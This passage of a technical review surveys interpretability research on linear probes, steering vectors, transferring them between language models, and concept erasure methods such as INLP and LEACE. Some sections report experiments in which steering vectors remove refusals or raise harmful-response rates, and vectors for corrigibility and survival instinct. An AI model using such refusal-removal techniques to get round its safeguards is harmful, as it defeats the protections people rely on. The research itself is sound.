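Sadeghi and Becker found a smaller gap for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. They gave each model 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed it to answer "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones. The steering vector was the average hidden state for questions where all six answers were wrong, minus the average for the other questions.

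They called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it and confident if at least four did. Steering changed the share of "I don't know" answers by the following number of percentage points:

| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

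Steering along the probe's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32, 28 and 18 points, and was clearly worse than steering along the mean difference only in LLaMA. Steering rarely corrected wrong answers, even when at least one sample had been correct. It corrected 3% to 11% of these, about as many as a random direction did.

The vector may represent declining to answer more than lacking knowledge. The models had already declined 68% to 92% of the questions with no correct answer, so the average for that group mostly reflects questions they were about to decline.

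A probe can still help with steering by identifying which inputs to steer on. When Sadeghi and Becker steered with the mean difference only on questions that the probe flagged, Qwen kept 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lost far fewer correct answers. LLaMA kept only 65%, and flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token worked better.

### Directions the later layers respond to

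If part of a probe's direction has little effect on the output, removing that part should improve steering. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first broke the effect of a small push v into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

J is the derivative of the model's output scores with respect to the hidden state, so Jv is how much the push changes each word's score. The vector r has a 1 for words that express the concept and a 0 for all others. The correlation and the standard deviations σ both weight each word by its current probability.

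The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, or σ(r), depends on how probable the concept's words already are. It is 0.5 when their total probability is 50%, but only 0.1 when that probability is 1%. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's words over others. When Shafran and Geva steered with mean differences, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the push could make the concept less likely.

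Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and these varied with the text. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probes. Shafran and Geva averaged the capacity calculation over many examples, found the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained probes using only those, which they call causal probes. The median steering score rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

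This is good evidence that ordinary probes use information in directions that hardly affect the output. For steering alone, causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which is much easier to compute. They are more useful when a single direction has to both read and steer. But restricting the probe can't guarantee that it will steer every input, because the direction that best promotes a concept depends on the text.

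### Errors that a probe can read but a vector cannot correct

For some concepts, even the mean difference doesn't steer the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied "overthinking" in Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. It counted an error as overthinking if the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but reached a wrong answer after long reasoning in the attempt being classified.

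A probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing them from other errors was much harder, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The abstract describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the detailed results give a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

Liu then tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 questions, and none reliably corrected the errors. With vectors specific to each type of error, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu checked, so the vectors weren't simply too weak. The same code also steered the model towards refusing requests, so a programming error is unlikely.

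One explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers. It was largely the same as a general direction from incorrect to correct answers, and pushing along that general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Moving a hidden state towards the average for correct answers apparently doesn't replace the reasoning needed to reach a correct answer. Removing the overthinking direction also lowered accuracy, by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average.

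Timing may also matter, because the mistake may already be in the text by the time the signal is readable. The probe read the last token of a finished response. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had started to reason, reached only 54.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

These results show that a concept can be moderately readable even when none of a wide range of fixed vectors can correct the behaviour that goes with it. Other kinds of change to the hidden states might still work, since a small neural network trained to edit them raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104.

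### Function vectors and the logit lens

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) builds function vectors for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Each function vector is a mean difference, the average final hidden state for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it perform the task.

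Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models, for 72 cases in all. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if it ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer of the unsteered model. Both succeeded in 58 cases, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. On the capitals task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

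In at least half of the ten cases where the lens fails, the hidden states contain the answer but the lens is too weak to read it. Nadaf trained a small non-linear probe and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. In five cases, the real probe passed the 10% threshold and clearly beat the control. For naming a word's first letter in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the real probe put the right answer in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens.

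The other five cases are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Three involve the colours of objects, where so few answers are possible that the control scored between 88% and 99%, leaving the real probe almost no room to do better. A fourth involves synonyms, where the probe was trained on only about 70 words and tested on words it had never seen, so its failure could easily be due to too little data.

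The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the lens counted as a success only if it identified the answer's first token at one position. Even after steering, the lens's success rate never exceeded 7.8% for capitals in the base Llama model. The logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own output, so if its success rate was still that low there, the answer must usually have come after the next token or begun with a different token from the one scored.

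Steering can work even if the answer really is absent at layer 4. The vector may specify the task ("name the capital"), which is a different concept from the answer ("Paris"), and the later layers can then find the answer. In support of this, Nadaf found that applying the output matrix to function vectors mostly gave meaningless tokens, even when the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. Since the function vector is itself a mean difference, it would probably work as a probe for whether the prompt contains examples of the task. The study therefore shows that a vector can make a model produce an answer that the logit lens can't read beforehand, but not that the model can be steered along a concept that no probe can read.

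### Steering vectors and sparse features

A vector that steers well may not match the model's own representation of the concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) by breaking steering vectors down into the features of sparse autoencoders. Shukla reasoned that if a vector represents a concept, the feature for that concept should show up in the breakdown. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Vectors trained directly to change the output had the largest effect on behaviour but were almost at right angles to the matching features.

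This is good evidence that successful steering doesn't identify the matching feature in a sparse autoencoder. It is weaker evidence that the vectors don't represent the concept, because autoencoders can be poor tools for analysing steering vectors. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* gives two reasons. Autoencoders are trained on ordinary hidden states, and a steering vector computed as the difference between two averages doesn't resemble one. They also can't represent negative amounts of a feature, which a steering vector may contain. For example, a vector that makes text more polite might need a negative amount of a "rude" feature.

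The features can match when a method allows negative amounts. *Line of Sight* (2025) broke down steering vectors into features, using vectors that changed one image class into another in a model that handles images and text. The positive features corresponded to the new class and the negative ones to the old class, and as few as 20 features steered about as well as the original vector. Image classes may be unusually easy to match, so this doesn't refute Shukla's result for text. Nadaf cites earlier work that found more than 800 vectors that all produced the same behaviour. Nearly all were at right angles to one another, so at most a few could point in nearly the same direction as any single feature.

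## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

A probe or steering vector from one model usually doesn't work in another, because the entries of the hidden state have no fixed meaning across training runs and their number can differ between models. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states are the same size, so a vector from one can be added directly to the other. In Llama-2, the model's own vector for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 64% to 91%, while Llama-3.1's vector lowered it to 56%. After translation by a linear map, Llama-3.1's vector worked as well as Llama-2's own, although the map had an advantage described below.

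If such maps work in general, developers could label examples once and reuse the resulting probe on later models, or look for directions in a small model, where experiments take less compute.

### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between their three models, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, in all six ordered pairs. Their procedure for carrying a direction from model A to model B is a good template:

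1. Run the same neutral texts through both models and record the hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker took 8,000 Wikipedia sentences and used each one twice, once in full and once cut off halfway. They recorded only the last token and always cut between words, so the recorded states belonged to the same word even though the models split text into tokens differently.
2. Fit M and c on 80% of the texts by ridge regression, which minimises Σ‖h_B − M·h_A − c‖² + α‖M‖². The other 20% of the texts determine the size of the penalty α.
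3. Measure R² on those held-out texts and on the texts about the concept. A map can fit Wikipedia well and still fit film reviews badly.
4. Carry the direction over, using the rule for probes or the rule for steering vectors.
5. Compare it with B's own direction for the concept. Both probes should score the same held-out examples, and both steering vectors should have the same side effect on neutral text.

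The researcher also has to match the layers. Sadeghi and Becker used the same relative depth in every model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, chose a layer in the smaller model and matched it to the layer in the larger model whose hidden states correlated most with its own.

### The two transfer rules

Let M and c map hidden states from A to B, and let N and e map them from B to A. Yao and colleagues' rules from the first section assume an invertible map. When the two models' hidden states differ in length, the map has no inverse, so N replaces the inverse and is fitted by a separate regression from B's hidden states to A's.

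If a steering vector v moves A's hidden state from h to h + v, the predicted hidden state of B moves by

(M(h + v) + c) − (M·h + c) = M·v

The constant cancels, so the steering vector becomes M·v in model B.

To apply A's probe w to B, one can predict A's hidden state from B's and then take the dot product:

w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + e) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·e

Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped, so the probe becomes Nᵀw. The constant w·e doesn't affect the AUROC.

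For example, suppose M doubles the first entry of a hidden state and halves the second, so that N halves the first and doubles the second. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) as a probe. The cosine between these is only 0.47, but adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models: (1, 1)·(1, 1) = 2 in A and (0.5, 2)·(2, 0.5) = 2 in B. Using (2, 0.5) as both the probe and the steering vector in B would raise the score by 4.25. If M is a rotation, both rules give the same vector.

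*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that adds the constant c to the carried steering vector. By the derivation above, this is a mistake. If c is (3, 0) in the example, (1, 1) becomes (5, 0.5) and the vector for the opposite concept, (−1, −1), becomes (1, −0.5), so both push the first entry up even though they should push it in opposite directions.

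Carrying a probe from A to B amounts to training a new probe in B, with the scores from A's probe in place of labels. With ridge regression, Nᵀw is exactly the result of fitting a regression that predicts those scores on the neutral texts from B's hidden states.

### Why the map should not see the concept

Carrying a direction can succeed even when the two models have nothing in common, if the map is fitted on the labelled examples of the concept. For probes, this follows from the regression above. On those examples, a good probe in A gives scores close to the labels, so the carried probe is close to one trained on B's hidden states with the labels themselves. Its success on new examples shows that the concept is readable in B, which an ordinary probe would also show.

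For steering vectors, suppose the map reproduces B's hidden states exactly on these texts, as it normally can when there are fewer texts than entries in A's hidden state. It then takes A's average over the positive examples to B's average over the same examples, and likewise for the negative ones. Subtracting gives

M(μ₊ − μ₋ in A) = μ₊ − μ₋ in B

The carried vector is B's own mean difference. It would be so even if A's hidden states were random numbers.

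Huang and colleagues' main experiment has this weakness because they fitted each map, by ordinary least squares, on the same contrasting pairs that defined the steering vector. They carried vectors for 11 concepts between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the carried vectors behaved almost exactly like the target model's own. For survival instinct, Llama-2's own vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 33.9% to 60.0%, and the two carried vectors raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%. The carried vectors also reproduced a failure. For a preference for short-term rewards, Llama-2's own vector lowered the probability slightly, from 74.6% to 73.3%, and the carried vectors lowered it to 73.0% and 73.6%. These results can't distinguish perfect transfer from a map that had simply learned the target's own vectors.

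A second experiment helps to distinguish the two explanations. Huang and colleagues fitted each map on pairs for a different concept from the one whose vector it carried. The effect of this change is clearest for harmful requests. Without steering, the three models gave harmful responses to at most 4% of these requests. Carried vectors raised this to 94% on average when the map was fitted on pairs about harmfulness. When it was fitted on another concept, the average was 51%, with a range of 32% to 94% across the six pairs of models. Some information about harmfulness therefore transfers between families, but much of the original success seems to depend on fitting the map on the same concept. Even the second experiment doesn't use neutral text, and the maps may have learned something from the format that several of the concepts share.

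The same caution applies to a transfer within the Qwen2 family. Steering Qwen2-0.5B with its own vector produced harmful responses at most 54% of the time, but transferring that vector to Qwen2-7B raised the larger model's rate above 85%. The map was again fitted on pairs about harmfulness, so it may have supplied much of the larger model's own vector.

### Transfer between families

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps only on Wikipedia sentences, so the maps could not learn the concepts from labelled pairs. The table shows how well each carried direction works in the target model, B, as a percentage of how well B's own direction works. For probes, the percentage is based on how far the AUROC is above 0.5. If B's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried one scores 0.90, the result is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. For steering, it is the carried vector's effect divided by the effect of B's own mean difference,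 with both measured at the same level of side effects.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
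| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Carried probes kept 81% to 91%, and carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93%. The probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases. Each model appears in eight of the cases, so they overlap heavily.

Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 0.8 strong and a share below 0.5 weak. By these rules, only LLaMA → Gemma on truthfulness showed strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering. Two sentiment cases, both into Qwen, showed strong transfer for the probe and for steering. The other nine cases were inconclusive because steering fell between the two thresholds. The rules also made it practically impossible to find that neither transferred, since that required the map to fit the concept texts at least 80% as well as neutral text, and no map came close. Sadeghi and Becker therefore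 describe the advantage of probes as a tendency.

Some of that tendency comes from the scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, so near the top a probe can get much worse while its AUROC falls only slightly. Suppose B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which corresponds to a gap of 2.66 standard deviations (d′) between the groups. A carried probe with only two thirds of that gap still has an AUROC of about 0.90 and keeps 84% of the above-chance score. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the gap, and they beat steering in 9 of 12 cases instead of 11. Those 9 were all six truthfulness cases and three of the six sentiment cases.

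The study's third concept, whether the model can answer a question, is less affected by the ceiling because the models' own probes had lower AUROCs, from 0.92 to 0.94. For this concept, carried probes kept 82% to 92% of d′, while carried steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the extra "I don't know" answers that the target's own vector produced on uncertain errors. The probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in all six pairs, which is the study's best evidence that reading transfers more reliably than steering.

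It is less clear whether the loss in steering comes from the models or from the maps. The maps had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia sentences, but only 0.23 to 0.47 on reviews and 0.13 to 0.26 on the questions and answers used for truthfulness. A bad map could well hurt steering more than probing. R² covers every entry of the hidden state, while a probe needs only one weighted sum of those entries to be accurate. An error in a steering vector pushes the model in irrelevant directions, which adds side effects that count toward the permitted limit.

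The comparison also used a regularised probe as the direction for reading but the mean difference for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same intermediate direction for both, steering transferred almost perfectly in three of the six truthfulness cases and kept 40% to 50% in the other three. So the size of the gap depends on the choice of direction as well as the models.

The experiment shows that the choice of transfer rule matters. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC under the probe rule, but between −10% and 17% under the steering rule. Steering vectors worked better under the steering rule in all 12 cases. Gemma is an extreme test because, as the previous section described, its mean difference is nearly useless as a probe but still works for steering. The two rules are identical for a map restricted to rotations and reflections, and this map carried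 probes about as well as the unrestricted maps in 10 of 12 cases. So for most of these pairs, reading the concept in another model did not require stretching the space. Sadeghi and Becker did not test steering with this map.

A carried vector can also steer a model without resembling the model's own vector, so a low cosine between the two does not show that transfer failed. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector but steered 72% and 70% as strongly. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie in directions unrelated to sentiment, which the carried vectors presumably avoided.

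### Transfer within a family

Models of one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, which makes transfer easier to test and less surprising. When two models use the same tokens, a researcher can fit the map on every position instead of only the last. Bello and colleagues hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus a constant approximately converts the hidden states of one into those of the other. They see the lack of a reliable way to match tokenizers as a major obstacle to extending the hypothesis, although Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by comparing only last tokens.

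Bello and colleagues fitted a map from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of general text. In their clearest test, they built a steering vector for refusal from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, carried it to the other model, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers to harmful requests. In both directions, the carried vector removed refusals much as the target model's own vector did. Each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so the test could miss moderate differences between the two vectors.

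Their larger test is weaker evidence than its high correlations suggest. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, they measured how strongly Gemma-2-9B preferred one answer, first with its own vector and then with the carried one. Averaged over steering strengths, the correlation between the two sets of preferences was between 0.73 and 0.98. But each correlation was computed across questions at a fixed strength. At a strength of zero, both runs use the same unsteered model, so the correlation is 1. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the model still tends to prefer the same answers on the same questions, which could happen even if the carried vector did nothing.

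Bello and colleagues also tried to predict the 16,384 feature vectors of a sparse autoencoder for the small model from those of one for the large model, and took the low error, about 114, as strong evidence for their hypothesis. This conclusion seems wrong. If the feature vectors have length one, as is usual for these autoencoders, predicting zero for every vector would give an error of √16,384 = 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated variables would reduce that to about 113 by overfitting alone. The random matrices they used for comparison had a much larger error, probably because their entries were larger.

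Chen and colleagues tested the map more strictly, using a method called stitching. They ran the first layers of one model, mapped the hidden states, and passed them to the later layers of the other model. They trained the maps in both directions together, with an objective that encouraged each map to invert the other. The table gives the average next-token loss on web text, where lower is better.

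| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No combination did better than the small model alone. For GPT-2, starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one did almost as well as the small model, but for Gemma-2 it was much worse. Mapping from the small model to the large one and back again raised the error by less than 1% in every pair. This test is easier to pass, because the training rewarded a low round-trip error and a map can be reversible even if the large model can't use the mapped states.

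Single directions transferred better than whole hidden states. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then applied them to hidden states mapped from Pythia-160M into the smaller model's space. These probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on Pythia-160M.

The steering experiments used the mean difference between English and another language to make Gemma-2 answer in that language, and tested this on 163 prompts. Vectors carried between the 2B and 9B models worked on average, but the languages fell into two groups. For some, the carried vector worked about as well as the target model's own, and for others it did almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

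Individual autoencoder features carried from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium showed a similar split. Features related to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well. Features related to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. This may be because larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings that the smaller model lacks. Even imperfect transfer can save computation. Carrying over a whole autoencoder and then training it further took 30% to 50% less computation than training one from scratch to a similar standard.

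*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to linear transfer. According to Bello and colleagues, it reports mixed or negative results for linear maps with a constant and relies mainly on a non-linear autoencoder to carry steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues also trained the mapping on the data that defined the vectors. This should have made linear transfer easier, so a lack of relevant text is unlikely to explain the failures. It also makes the non-linear mapping's successes weaker evidence that the models share a representation.

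These results don't show how much harder transfer is between model families than within one, because Sadeghi and Becker used different concepts and measures of success from those used by Chen and colleagues and by Bello and colleagues. A fair comparison would test the same concepts within and between families, with maps fitted on the same neutral texts.

### Do models converge on the same representation?

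In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted by Huang and colleagues). If this is right, we would expect probes and steering vectors to transfer between models, because each model's hidden states would describe the same thing in a different way.

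Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as the same representation, as Yao and colleagues' argument implies. For example, two models' representations could be related by an invertible linear map but not by a rotation. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that good models represent every feature in the same way. They defend the weaker claim that models share many features. Their results fit this claim, since some languages and meanings transferred and others did not.

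Linear transfer is more specific evidence for convergence than an overall similarity score. A map fitted on Wikipedia, without any labels, transferred a truthfulness probe between models from three developers, which would be hard to explain if each model arranged the concept in its own way. The rotation-only map also worked for probes, which suggests that the models share some angles too.

But both models process the same texts, so a map can match features as simple as the identity of the last word. A sentiment probe could then transfer because both models represent the word "terrible". The word-count and untrained-model baselines from the section on controls would help test for this. If a probe carried from an untrained model did nearly as well, we could infer little from the transfer about what the two models learned in training.

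The maps explained at most 47% of the variance on concept texts, and steering vectors usually lost a substantial part of their effect when carried to another model. Sceptics can also cite these losses, but the evidence is ambiguous because a map fitted on more varied text might do better.

Shared training data could also explain the successful transfers. Models from one family learn from much the same text, so transfer between them is a weak test of a claim about networks trained on different data. Even models from different developers probably learn from many of the same web pages. "Converging" also describes a trend, but these experiments compare models at a single point. To test the trend, researchers could transfer the same concepts between pairs of increasingly capable models and check whether less performance is lost each time.

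## Erasing a concept from hidden states

The goal of linear erasure is to make every linear probe for a concept fail. Researchers erase concepts to stop a classifier from relying on them, as with gender in hiring, or to find out whether a model uses them.

### Removing one direction

The basic operation is projection, which subtracts the part of h that lies along a unit vector u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

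With h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Every projected state, including h′, has a dot product of zero with u, so a probe with weights u gives them all the same score.

Other probes may still detect a concept after one probe's direction is removed. In the earlier example, the concept raises two entries by 2 each, and the second entry is much noisier. The best probe was (0.99, 0.11), with an AUROC of 0.93. After that direction is projected away, the two groups still differ by 1.8 along the remaining direction, (−0.11, 0.99), and a new probe there has an AUROC of 0.66.

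*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a probe, projects its direction away, and repeats with a new probe until none beats guessing the most common class. The paper tested INLP on GloVe vectors for words that leaned male, leaned female or were neutral, labelled by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction. After removing ten hand-picked directions, including that one, a linear classifier still recovered the labels 80.7% of the time. Ten rounds of INLP cut this to 54.4%. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones, with accuracy falling from 100% to 49.3%.

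Each round also removes any other information along the removed direction. In the two-entry example, a second round would leave nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies represented by BERT, an earlier language model with 768-entry hidden states. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Much of this damage is avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection along the mean difference hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less. In the two-entry example, projecting away the direction (0.71, 0.71) brings the AUROC to 0.5 in one step.

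### When every linear probe fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean hidden state. This is why the mean difference is the right direction to remove. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss used in logistic regression, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction.

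That property gives one half of the proof. A linear probe's average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class mean, so its average loss on the class is at least what it would be if every example were at that mean. If all the class means are equal, the probe would make the same prediction for every example in that case, so its actual loss is at least that of a constant guess.

For the other half, suppose a constant guess is already optimal for log loss, and let p be the share of positive examples. The best constant guess is the probability p. Starting from there with all weights at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

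average of (p − y)h = −p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. At an optimum the slope must be zero, so the means must be equal. If they differ, a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss, and the resulting probe beats the constant guess.

The theorem doesn't cover every way of scoring a probe. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose negatives always score 0, while positives score 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.75. A probe fitted with log loss would not find this score, because its loss is lowest when its weights are zero.

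### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Many edits make the means equal, including replacing every hidden state with zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the hidden states least on average. Write δ for the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋, μ for the overall mean, and w = Cov(h)⁻¹δ for the weights of the Fisher probe, up to scale. For two groups, Belrose and colleagues' formula reduces to

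h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

LEACE therefore uses the best direction for reading the concept to determine how far to move each hidden state, and moves it along the difference between the two class means. With more than two classes, it rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, projects away every direction correlated with the labels, and reverses the rescaling.

In the two-entry example, δ = (2, 2) and w is proportional to (9, 1). If a state differs from the overall mean by (0, 5), LEACE subtracts only (0.5, 0.5), because the second entry is noisy and a high value there is weak evidence of the concept. Projection along the mean difference subtracts (2.5, 2.5), because it doesn't account for the noise. Both methods make the means equal, but LEACE moves states by an average squared distance of 3.8, compared with 7 for the projection.

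LEACE makes the least change on average, but it can move an individual state further than another method would. It minimises the average for ordinary squared distance and for every other squared distance defined by an inner product. For small edits, such a distance can approximate the change in a model's output, which is reassuring about side effects. Large edits can still change the output in ways these distances don't capture.

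For gender in BERT's biographies, LEACE brought linear classifiers down to chance, and profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Four clusters that no linear probe can separate

Equal means can coexist with a concept that is perfectly recoverable. Take the first section's example of a label that depends on whether two entries agree, and place the hidden states in four equal clusters:

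| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 1 | 1 |
| With the concept | −1 | −1 |
| Without it | 1 | −1 |
| Without it | −1 | 1 |

Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the states unchanged. No straight line separates the groups. The best line cuts off one cluster and classifies 75% of the examples correctly, but a logistic regression would return weights of zero.

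A network with two hidden units solves the problem. One unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂) and the other computes max(0, −h₁ − h₂). Their sum is 2 with the concept and 0 without it, so a threshold at 1 separates the groups perfectly, even if the points in each cluster are slightly spread out.

The example also shows that a concept erased over a whole dataset can still be readable within parts of it. Among states whose second entry is 1, the first entry alone determines the answer, so a linear probe restricted to those states is always right. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender could be hidden across a set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. Experiments by He and colleagues showed the same problem in image models. After LEACE erased information about whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, the tube's presence was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

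They also proved that if the concept is correlated with a task label, no edit can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group while preserving a linear signal for the task. Their variant of LEACE therefore equalises the mean hidden states of the concept's classes only within each task group, and the task label still carries some information about the concept.

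### Non-linear readers and the cost of stopping them

Real hidden states retain information that linear probes miss. In the GloVe experiment, after INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also non-linear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one non-linear classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

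According to Belrose and colleagues, a linear classifier can recover an erased concept from the class probabilities of another linear classifier built on the erased states, because turning scores into probabilities is a non-linear step. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) examines the common assumption that a classifier built on erased states must ignore the concept.

Erasing a concept so that non-linear readers can't recover it has proved difficult. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) blocked particular types of non-linear reader but didn't protect against other types. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block all non-linear readers without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. For example, a concept might be present in encrypted form, and they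 suspect that erasing it would be at least as hard as decoding it.

Recent methods try to make the groups' entire distributions match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) searches for a projection that does this and lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. In the four-cluster example, deleting the second entry would work, because the first entry is 1 or −1 equally often in both groups. But it would also delete everything else the second entry represented.

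In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much task accuracy is lost as a concept is erased. Their method, Obliviator, reduces a general measure of statistical dependence in many small steps, and they tested the strongest of several non-linear readers after each step. On biographies and two sets of tweets, the best earlier methods left these readers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. The loss in task accuracy was smaller for more capable models and when the method had labels for the task it was meant to preserve. With profession labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek's representations reduced profession accuracy only mildly.

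Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a smaller loss in task accuracy without using task labels. They train an encoder to compress each hidden state and a decoder to rebuild it from the compressed version plus the correct value of the concept. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a training penalty helps keep it out. On BERT's representations of biographies, with gender accuracy near chance at 56%, profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 61% for Obliviator with profession labels and 56% without them. On LLaMA's representations, the new method's profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was 63%. Chance accuracy is the same for both models because it depends on the share of men and women in the dataset, so some information about gender evidently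 remained.

The method's guarantee holds only if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is exactly independent of the concept, and training doesn't ensure either. The method also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. In the biographies, some professions have many more women than others, so a representation that reveals the profession must also reveal something about gender.

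### Amnesic probing

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states, then measured how well the model could still predict words. If a property is readable but removing it doesn't affect the model's predictions, the model probably doesn't use it at that point.

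Any large edit can damage a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. Word accuracy was 94% before any edit.

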